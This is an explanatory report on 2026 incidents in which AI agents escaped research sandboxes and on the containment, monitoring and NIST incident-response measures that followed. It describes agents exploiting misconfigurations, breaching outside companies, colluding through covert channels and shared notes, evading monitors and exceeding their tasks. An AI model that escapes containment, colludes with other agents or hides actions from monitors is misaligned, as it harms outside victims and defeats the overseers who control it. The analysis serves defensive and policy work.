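After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped the frontier research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed its computing jobs, such as training runs and tests, one by one to decide which could safely resume. On 18 August OpenAI published the rules it was applying and said it had only started to put them in place.

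### The rules of 18 August

Any workload that runs code written by a model, or other code OpenAI doesn't trust, now needs a stronger sandbox. So does software that only processes a model's output, because a malicious output could take over the program that reads it.

OpenAI also redesigned its networks so that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. The service that fetched software packages had been this kind of weak point in July. OpenAI says it has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that an account holds even when its current task doesn't require them.

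Monitoring changed most. Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. The new system begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

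If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and should pause the activity if they can't. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* calls this pause a requirement, but OpenAI says only that the teams are "expected to" pause. Even so, the rule reverses the response on 27 June, when the people on call saw an alert and advised that the run could continue.

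The rules differ in scope, and the strictest apply to Astra, a model that OpenAI had not yet released. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

| Control | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Stronger sandboxes | Workloads that run untrusted code, or software that a model's output could compromise |
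| Network isolation | Higher-risk and untrusted workloads |
| Strictest security level | Workloads involving Astra or models built for cybersecurity, and all other cyber-related work |
| Monitoring of training and tests | All RL training and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Monitoring of all tool use | Everything Astra does with tools, including outside training and evaluation |

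If OpenAI meets both of its 30-minute targets, a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after monitors first flag it. That would be fast enough to interrupt an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which took days, but too slow for a case like Mythos 5's malicious package, which did its damage within about an hour.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). This test probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had already studied the attack and used what it learned to make them better at spotting that type of behaviour.

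### Training in an offline world

A month later, on 20 September, another model escaped containment when an agent in a training run used an error in a network setting to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI had already removed live internet access from frontier training and given its models a stored copy of the web, according to the company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

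OpenAI used the pause to attack its own research environment with teams of agents running on the models with the greatest cyber ability. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, groups the agents' findings into escapes from virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that OpenAI meant to keep separate. Some agents signalled to each other through side effects of shared hardware, the kind of covert channel that Lampson described in 1973.

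The paths to the internet came from connections that OpenAI had deliberately kept for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the agents found flaws in "almost every one of these services". OpenAI says it has since patched software, tightened network restrictions and reported the flaws to vendors. It also added checks for agents that try to collaborate without permission.

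OpenAI concluded overall, in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, that the agents had found no way online that was both easy to use and possible to hide from its monitors. This does not rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would detect, so the environment is only as safe as the monitors and the people who respond to them.

Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI has reserved computing power for continuous attacks of this kind, and now includes the results in the safety cases it uses to decide whether a training run or evaluation can go ahead. Three days before the restart, OpenAI had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

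OpenAI's new policy could still allow some tests to stay online, because the company says live internet access is unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". OpenAI also intends to keep training offline only until better safeguards justify wider access, and Engadget points out that it didn't explain what those improvements would be.

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a faster way to stop a run. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that each research task has its own identifier, and that the software running the model must get permission from Control Room before it produces an answer. Once somebody stops the task, Control Room denies permission. The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly. If Control Room fails, the models can't produce anything until it is back, a rule that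 applied to frontier research first. Any task in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case.

The 35 seconds begin only after the decision to stop. A person may still take half an hour to make that decision, but the monitor, which is itself a model, can now trigger a stop directly. According to OpenAI, the monitor also detected the September escape. If that is right, it is an improvement on July, when the company learned of its agents' attack far too late.

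### Anthropic's blocks and the other developers

Anthropic had a different fault to fix. Its models had reached outsiders through a connection that nobody had closed. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In a security drive that began in April, it had set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, but it had overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran.

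Anthropic built a classifier to detect when a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape, or unexpectedly gets online. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking the action first is better than OpenAI's approach when a single command can do the damage, but it only works if the classifier identifies the command as dangerous.

RL training needed a modified version because it adjusts a model according to its score. If blocked actions lowered that score, a model that disguised them would score higher, and training would reinforce the disguise. Anthropic says it designed the training version so that training would not reward evading it.

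The company also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests into stronger sandboxes and searched the records of recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking the sandbox to reach something outside, but it found several configuration errors that models had used. None of these errors led to a breach of outside systems.

Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices that it says it also follows. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model's own API, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation. The tester first has the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Someone also confirms that the task has a solution. OpenAI would have caught many of the tasks behind the Hugging Face attack if it had made this check.

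One of the practices is for testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The second sentence describes the environment, and in Anthropic's own cases it was false. An instruction still applies even if somebody has misconfigured the network.

In October Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations after finding less severe cases in which Claude had misused real websites, some run by US government agencies. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restrictions will stay until the company can establish that its safeguards are reliable. In Anthropic's tests, its new blocking tools stopped all of the reported cases, but their performance on cases nobody has found yet would be more informative.

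Other developers have published far less. *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, said Gemini had guessed credentials for websites it thought were part of its test. Google described one measure, a change to its testing partner's process. Meta and xAI have not publicly described new controls comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

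### What the measures cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference (running a model to produce output) adds roughly 20% to the compute the inference uses. A developer with $100 million worth of monitored inference would spend about $20 million more on monitoring. If a developer monitored only a tenth of its inference, monitoring would add about 2% to its total inference bill. OpenAI warns that the figure varies a lot between workloads, and it excludes the computing power set aside for attacking OpenAI's own sandboxes.

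The delays are harder to price.

| Developer | What it stopped or postponed in 2026 | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Still on hold on 26 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
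| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, from November |

Adding these periods together would be misleading, because each pause stopped different work while other work continued. OpenAI ran smaller training experiments while its largest run was on hold. It described the overall effect as "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It also shelved the release of GPT‑6.1 Astra, giving up whatever the model would have earned in the meantime.

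The August pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any part of its development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also concluded that Astra posed a critical cyber risk, a finding that committed it to pausing under its Preparedness Framework. If that explanation is right, a voluntary policy triggered an expensive pause, although OpenAI itself decided when the policy applied and when the safeguards were good enough to continue.

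Anthropic's pause in RL training followed the incidents more directly. Nolan (2026) links the pause to two incidents that came to light around the end of July, including Mythos 5's actions during AISI's test. Before the summer, the company had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he wanted stronger safeguards before training a more capable model and that no incident had caused the six-week delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and compliance work during the delay. It now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters, but the stated purpose is to make the weights harder to steal, so this spending is mainly for weight security.

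### Can isolation hold a model that finds new flaws?

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, mostly assesses other people's arguments in this dispute. They disagree about how far any barrier can be trusted when the model it contains can discover vulnerabilities that the barrier's builders don't know about.

The incidents give defenders of isolation considerable support. Green recounts that when OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, it didn't patch a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks. Anthropic's models didn't have to defeat a barrier. Such failures show that the companies ran their sandboxes badly, but they are little evidence of what a good sandbox could contain.

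Many people concluded that the laboratories should simply unplug the models. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained in September that nearly every post he wrote drew five to ten comments saying so, according to *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a report by the Greek technology site InfoCom. He answered that training depends on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. In October OpenAI announced that it was training its frontier models without internet access, so the commenters had a stronger case than he acknowledged.

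InfoCom also reports a stronger objection from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. OpenAI's change does not refute him, because it disconnected only the models from the internet, not whole data centres. An agent can still attack the connections that a developer keeps for its staff and monitoring, as OpenAI's own tests showed.

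Those tests are the best evidence against relying on isolation. After OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its research environment, its agents found flaws in nearly every service still connected to the outside. Other developers have no obvious reason to expect better results against their own models, which also improve with each generation.

The number of attempts makes this worse. Suppose a sandbox has two barriers and each fails in one run out of 100 (these figures are invented). If the failures are independent, one run in 10,000 gets through both. Over the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed in July, that would still mean about 14 escapes. If both barriers contain the same faulty software, the second adds almost no protection and the total approaches 1,400. Failures become even less independent when agents share what they learn, as OpenAI's did.

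OpenAI and Anthropic have both concluded that they need several kinds of defence. In a November post, as summarised by IT之家, OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident showed that sandboxing alone is not enough for highly capable models. Anthropic says that training may not prevent unintended actions without restricted access and monitoring.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests that faulty training tasks can make a model more likely to break containment. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real RL environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen on real machines,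 but it gives developers a reason to repair faulty training tasks as well as sandboxes.

Repairing training environments is slow work. During a month-long freeze in the spring, before any of the incidents were public, Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic's pre-release checks had also missed the severity of the misalignment that the summer's cases revealed. The company describes the field as "unsettled science".

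On this evidence, isolation is well worth having and works best for tasks that need nothing from outside, which now include most of OpenAI's frontier training. It helps much less during internal deployment, when the developer relies more on monitoring, and outsiders have already found gaps in that monitoring.

### What outsiders have been able to check

Almost everything known about the new controls comes from the companies that built them. The most detailed outside check so far covered OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff.

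The two external groups found several flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the groups have not verified this. They assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, so their findings don't show how well the August version works.

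METR estimated that 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring (CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*). The other 6% to 25% was not monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and METR could not independently disclose anything it removed.

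Anthropic planned to review its own incidents with METR. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, questioned in a letter whether the company would have found those incidents on its own, since it did not begin searching until two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's real-time classifier is meant to catch such incidents without outside prompting, but the only figure for its success rate so far comes from the company.

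On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

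Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Under its agreement, Apollo will have a team of six work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

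None of the four assignments, as ITPro describes them, is to test whether the sandboxes hold, so the public still depends on OpenAI's report of what its own agents found.

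## What a containment standard would require

OpenAI and Anthropic had no common requirement to follow when they rebuilt their defences in 2026. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the fullest official draft of one, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, on 16 October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA particularly had in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards.

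Most of the advice is ordinary computer security. An article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), describes the document as a checklist of existing methods with no fundamentally new ones. Security teams already know most of these methods, which makes the document easier to adopt. The new parts concern agents that act without instruction.

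### What counts as a control incident

Uninstructed actions by one or more agents count as a control incident only if they are significant and compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. These policies, controls and measures can be implicit. An incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it affects no outsiders.

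This covers more than breaking out of a sandbox. The agencies' examples include exploiting a misconfiguration that a person introduced by mistake, as happened in Anthropic's cases. They also include making unauthorised payments, sending unauthorised messages to outsiders and manipulating physical machinery. Because a policy can be implicit, what AISI's agents did would still count even though AISI had not forbidden them from targeting real people.

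A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one. An OpenAI agent's failed attempt to break into the company's package service on 8 May was arguably a near-miss. A developer using this definition would have had a warning on file two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

Two terms in the definition are hard to apply. The agencies don't say what makes an action "significant", and they leave a scoring system for severity to future work, so for now two developers could read identical logs and report different numbers of incidents. "Uninstructed" is unclear when agents talk to each other. An agent doesn't count as acting uninstructed if its operator or an adversary told it to act, but many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack after reading messages from other agents. The sensible reading is to treat the agents as one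 group that nobody instructed, and the phrase "one or more" in the definition supports this.

### Prepare

Practice 1 covers technical controls, which developers should build "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Each agent gets only the information, systems and tools it needs for its task. A strict allowlist limits its network access where possible, and any connection it needs runs through a monitored gateway. Its instructions state the scope of the task and any restrictions.

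Where possible, developers should also discard infrastructure after one use and let agents communicate only through intended channels. OpenAI's agents left notes for each other on a shared service that kept running after their individual tasks ended. Replacing that service after every run would have wiped the notes.

The agencies want developers to look for persistence mechanisms, which are ways for an agent to leave something running after its task ends. Developers should pay the most attention to channels through which an agent could copy the model's weights or run the model unmonitored. They should also write a policy that sets out in advance how to respond to defined scenarios, have software enforce it automatically, and be able to stop an agent quickly.

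People and AI systems should both attack these controls before the developer relies on them. The agencies would allow AI attackers only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. They also leave for future work the question of how to use AI attackers safely around such systems.

Practice 2 is to prepare the organisation by setting criteria for recognising incidents, running drills, opening a channel for outsiders to report problems, and bringing in independent auditors and evaluators. National Law Review adds that developers should carry out a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and start only when their leadership is satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover several runs, which saves work, but RL training changes the model, so the assessment can go out of date before the last run.

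### Detect

Under Practice 3, developers monitor for unexpected activity. They first define each agent's intended boundary and the actions it may take. They then watch the model, the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), the host machine and the network. The monitoring covers the agent's reasoning and outputs as well as its actions.

Practice 4 is about whether the monitors can be trusted. Agents must not be able to reach the monitoring software or its logs, and people and AI systems should try to defeat the monitors. The developer should also treat everything an agent writes as a possible attack on the monitor reading it. This is a real danger when the monitor is a language model, because the agent's text becomes part of the monitor's input.

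The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys like those RAND recommends at SL3. They take little effort to set up and should cause few false alarms, but they won't detect an agent that takes a route without one.

### Respond

Under Practice 5, the developer preserves the evidence after an incident: the model's weights, intermediate versions from training, the environment, the logs, and the actions that a control rejected, which show what the agent was trying to do. The logs should be tamper-resistant, time-stamped and detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct the agent's steps. National Law Review points out that keeping this evidence may conflict with a company's privacy obligations and existing rules on deleting data, and advises resolving any conflict before an incident.

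People should verify the key facts, and models from outside the original model's family should cross-check them. The independent investigators of the Hugging Face attack did not meet this requirement because they relied on one of the models involved.

Practice 6 is to shut the activity down. The developer needs policies for stopping agents when they act in unintended ways, when a control fails, and when a monitor goes down or somebody tampers with it. Software should stop the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents. Staff should then revoke any credentials the agents obtained, rebuild compromised environments, and remove backdoors and hidden communication channels. They should also find the root cause, since fixing only the flaw the agent used may leave others like it.

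### Recover

Practice 7 requires the developer to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. The developer rebuilds from verified versions of the weights and software, and patches or reports the flaws that the agent exploited. It also checks that the monitors, logs, allowlists, shutdown mechanisms and access limits all work, and documents why it decided to restart and what risk remains.

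One suggested check is to replay the incident and see whether the new controls would catch it. This is worthwhile, but it tests only the known route. A day after OpenAI's July tests resumed, its agents got back on the internet through a different flaw, which only a new search had much chance of finding.

For incidents during training, the agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which should neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make it harder to detect next time. Anthropic had the same concern when it adapted its classifier for RL training.

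### Report

Practice 8 is to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those whose systems it used only to reach another target. The developer should share timelines and transcripts with the victims' incident responders, and lessons with the companies that supply its models, tests and infrastructure.

Under Practice 9, developers first meet their legal duties to the government, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and then voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to CAISI and the NSA. The voluntary reports should explain what the agent did without permission and why, which a normal report on a compromised computer might leave out.

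Practice 10 is to inform the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible". An assessor would struggle to enforce that wording. OpenAI could argue that its 29-day wait over the Medicare breach met that requirement, but the wait would clearly break a 72-hour limit.

### The people on the receiving end

In TechRadar, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices are written for laboratories and leave their victims unprotected. He says that about half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party, and that none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

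His most useful criticism is that the agencies' four monitoring layers leave out identity logs, which cover the accounts, access tokens and permissions an agent uses to act on other systems. When an agent logs in to a company's cloud service, the service records the login itself. A victim can then check the developer's version of events against a record the agent didn't write.

Logs may be deleted before investigators need them. Many organisations keep such logs for 90 days. OpenAI first wrote about the Medicare breach after 84 days, which would have left six days to save the evidence under that policy. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm Gemini's break-ins, and by then logs from the start of the incident would have been deleted under a 90-day policy.

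He recommends that companies keep these logs longer, store them where agents can't alter them, and give each agent its own short-lived credential. Companies should also revoke an agent's access themselves, because under Practice 6 the laboratory revokes only the credentials it controls.

The document asks developers to notify victims and to accept reports from them, so the objection that it ignores victims is overstated. Identity is not entirely missing either. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the agencies cite separate guidance on protecting identity tokens. But there is still a gap in monitoring, which a standard could close by adding identity as a fifth layer and requiring developers to give victims the details they need to search their own logs.

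### What NIST plans next

Some of this may come from NIST's follow-up work. Its Internal Report 8621 summarises a workshop on 14 May 2026 that more than 400 people attended. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for the workshop, traces the work to the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for the government to build AI into its existing incident response methods.

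Workshop participants thought the usual security methods would not fully suit AI agents. Security staff normally contain an intruder by isolating the affected machine, but an agent may hold permissions on several connected services, so isolating one machine may not stop it. ExecutiveGov reports that participants identified containment by authorisation as an area needing attention. In this approach, responders revoke the agent's permissions on every service it is using. Investigators also have trouble reproducing incidents, because the same model can behave differently under similar conditions.

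NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. According to MeriTalk, Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that cause harm. Part B is the one that matters for containment. NIST may also revise its guidance on logs and is drafting separate advice on the security of AI data centres, Mondaq reports.

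Task Group 8 of NIST's AI Consortium is due to work on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents. It brings together organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. MeriTalk says it has not yet been convened, but its members had already commented on the October practices, so some version of it evidently exists.

The road map has no deadlines. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), presented at the workshop, dates the second revision of SP 800-61 to 2012 and the third to 2025. Another 13-year wait seems unlikely given the attention the subject now gets, but frontier models change within months.

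### Scoring a sandbox

The ten practices describe what a developer should build but not how to compare one sandbox with another. georgebuilds' *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published in March 2026 and still under community review, is an attempt to provide a method for this. It recommends using the taxonomy to compare products and find their gaps. A version of the scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, is written as instructions for an AI assistant.

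The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers. An assessor scores the strength of each from 0 to 4, according to how the sandbox enforces its limits:

- 0: nothing enforces the limit.
- 1: the limit depends on cooperation, and a program inside can ignore it.
- 2: software enforces the limit. A program inside is not supposed to be able to bypass it, but an operator could reconfigure it.
- 3: the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the limit, and nobody can undo it once it is in place.
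- 4: the thing to be protected does not exist inside the sandbox at all. A sandbox with no network device is an example.

Assessors also grade how finely each layer can be controlled and note which systems it runs on. The strength scores, listed in order, form a "fingerprint" for the product.

In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software company, tried the method on the environment behind the Hugging Face attack. Using only public disclosures, he could score fewer than half of the layers with any confidence.

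| Layer | Question | Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | What separates the agent's code from the host machine? | No mechanism named |
| 2. Resource limits | Can the agent use up processing power, memory, disk space or time? | Not disclosed |
| 3. Filesystem | What can it read, write or delete? | Not disclosed |
| 4. Network | What can it communicate with? | 2 |
| 5. Credentials | Can it see, use or leak passwords and keys? | 0 or 1 |
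| 6. Action governance | Can it do destructive or unauthorised things? | 0 or 1 |
| 7. Observability | Can staff see what it did, when and why? | Partial |

The taxonomy also has rules for particular threats. For example, a sandbox counts as addressing data theft only if layers 3, 4 and 5 all score at least 2. Specific scores are an improvement on a developer calling its sandbox "highly isolated", because an outsider can dispute them.

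The project has scored 26 products, but nearly all the scores rely on documentation rather than hands-on testing, although a probe for checking real sandboxes is available. The scale also measures a barrier's type, not its quality, so a kernel limit scores 3 even if the kernel has an undiscovered flaw. When a developer combines products, the guide takes the highest score at each layer, which assumes that adding one product doesn't create a vulnerability in another.

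Coder's chief executive found two omissions himself. No layer covers the response to a containment failure, such as an automatic stop or the replacement of stolen credentials. Layer 7 also gives credit for good logs regardless of how quickly a warning reaches a person. OpenAI had logs in July, but no one acted on them in time.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to test how well an unreleased model can find security flaws. The test has 500 tasks, the usual filters are off, and the agents need to install software while they work. The developer therefore provides an internal download service that fetches packages from the internet. The details of this example are invented.

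| Layer | Original set-up | Score | Changed set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | A separate virtual machine for each agent | 4 | Same | 4 |
| 2. Resource limits | Caps enforced by the kernel | 3 | Same | 3 |
| 3. Filesystem | Kernel blocks access outside the task's folder | 3 | Same | 3 |
| 4. Network | Download service is the only way out | 2 | Packages on a read-only disk, no network device | 4 |
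| 5. Credentials | All agents share one readable password for the service | 0 | No password needed | 4 |
| 6. Action governance | Written instructions to attack only the target | 1 | Same | 1 |
| 7. Observability | Logging software that the agent could switch off | 1 | Logs recorded outside the virtual machine | 4 |

The sandbox fails the rule on data theft because of its score for credentials, which is its lowest. The developer could easily fix this by keeping the password outside the sandbox and having other software add it to each request. Layers 3, 4 and 5 would then score 3, 2 and 4, and the sandbox would pass.

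It still shouldn't run the test, because the download service is connected to the internet and accepts requests from 500 agents chosen for their ability to find flaws. If one agent finds a flaw in the service, all of them may have a way out. A barrier that scores 2 may be enough for a coding assistant of modest ability, but it is weak protection against a model whose task is to break software.

The better change is to remove the service. Staff download the packages beforehand, check them, and put them on a read-only disk attached to each virtual machine. The agents then have no network to attack and no shared service on which to leave each other messages. This is less convenient, because staff won't predict every package. If 20 of the 500 tasks turn out to need packages that aren't on the disk, the developer should add them between runs, without opening a connection, and then rerun those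 tasks.

Action governance can stay at 1 because the test is meant to measure what the model can do with few restraints. The developer accepts that weakness only because the network layer now scores 4.

The standard would also require several conditions that the fingerprint doesn't cover. The developer has to confirm that every task has a solution, plant a canary, and show in a drill that touching it stops the run automatically. The developer should then have the model try to escape under close supervision. This test matters even with no network device, because OpenAI's agents found ways out of virtual machines in its tests. If an attempt succeeds, the developer has to fix the flaw and repeat the test before the run can start. If no attempt succeeds, a senior person signs off on the remaining risk.

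### Tying the score to the danger

A developer can't tell from a fingerprint how strong the sandbox has to be, so a standard would also need a hazard scale, which assigns each level of danger a minimum set of safeguards. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels worked this way for weight security, but Babcock and colleagues did not tie their three levels of containment to particular risks.

Containment levels could depend on what the agent can do. An agent that can't exploit even well-known flaws might need a network score of only 2. One that can exploit known flaws might need 3, with monitoring. One that discovers new flaws might need 4 or, if it can't work offline, an automatic stop and two barriers that share no software. These figures are only illustrative, but a scale like this would replace the argument over the download service with a rule.

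Developers would have trouble placing a new model on the scale, because they have to contain it before they have measured its ability. The cautious solution is to assume that an untested model is at least one level above its predecessor, and to relax the safeguards only after testing. Developers would object to the cost, perhaps reasonably for small updates. RL training also needs repeated checks, because a model can move up a level during a run.

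A model's danger depends on its access as well as its ability. The same model can do more harm with an employee's credentials than on an isolated computer, so a scale based on capability alone would be better suited to tests than to internal deployment.

### Triggers, pass marks and testers

The October practices apply to "highly capable" agents on "long-horizon tasks" but give no measurement for deciding when a model qualifies. A score on a named cybersecurity test might be a usable trigger. The test would have to measure what the model can do with its filters off, and it would need to be replaced regularly because developers' models soon become too capable for such tests.

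Pass marks are harder to set. The taxonomy's thresholds come closest, but they concern how the barrier is built, not how long it lasts under attack. Suppose a standard required a test in which agents try to escape, and all 300 attempts failed. The developer could be about 95% confident that the true escape rate is below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or roughly 5%. That bound is too weak for a developer that may run hundreds of thousands of tests. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 attempts, all of them failures.

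Even those figures assume that the attempts are independent and resemble real runs. Attempts aren't independent if agents share discoveries, and they don't resemble real runs if models behave differently when they think they are being tested, as models appeared to do in some of Anthropic's simulations. A test method would therefore have to specify the attacking model, its tools, its time limit and whether it may cooperate with other agents. It would also have to require a new test whenever a stronger model becomes available.

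Whoever runs the test also has to be qualified. The agencies recommend independent auditors and evaluators but don't explain how a developer or regulator would recognise a competent one. Experience alone isn't enough. Irregular built the environments from which Anthropic's models reached real companies, and AISI, one of the most experienced government testers, had an incident of its own. Under an accreditation scheme, inspectors would have to check the testers' own sandboxes before relying on their assessments of other organisations' sandboxes.

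## Political and public pressure for binding rules, June to December 2026

NIST's October practices are voluntary, but in the second half of 2026 campaigners, state attorneys general and members of Congress pushed for binding rules. By early December the largest developers had promised to accept more outside scrutiny and California had sued OpenAI, but Congress had passed no law on containment.

### The order of 2 June

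President Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May, but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version on 2 June, according to a summary by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the NSA and other agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. If a model crosses a threshold, the director of the NSA designates it a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval. OpenAI's agents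 had already broken into Hugging Face by 4 August, when *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials had finished the framework on time.

The framework would have done little to prevent that attack. It covers the weeks before a release, but most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. The classified threshold could still serve as a trigger for a containment standard, because it measures the ability that makes an agent hard to contain, and developers can ask about a model that is still under development. At present, the developer of a model that crosses the threshold is only invited to share it with the government and has no duty to isolate it.

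Outsiders also can't check the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch mistakes. It recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already hold defence contracts and don't depend on developers for money.

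The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. This applies more readily to ordinary criminals than to AI escapes, in which, according to the developers, no person directed the break-in.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026). It asked very little of them.

### Promises in September

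After the summer's incidents, some of the pressure came from inside the industry. Employees wrote a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and then, on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

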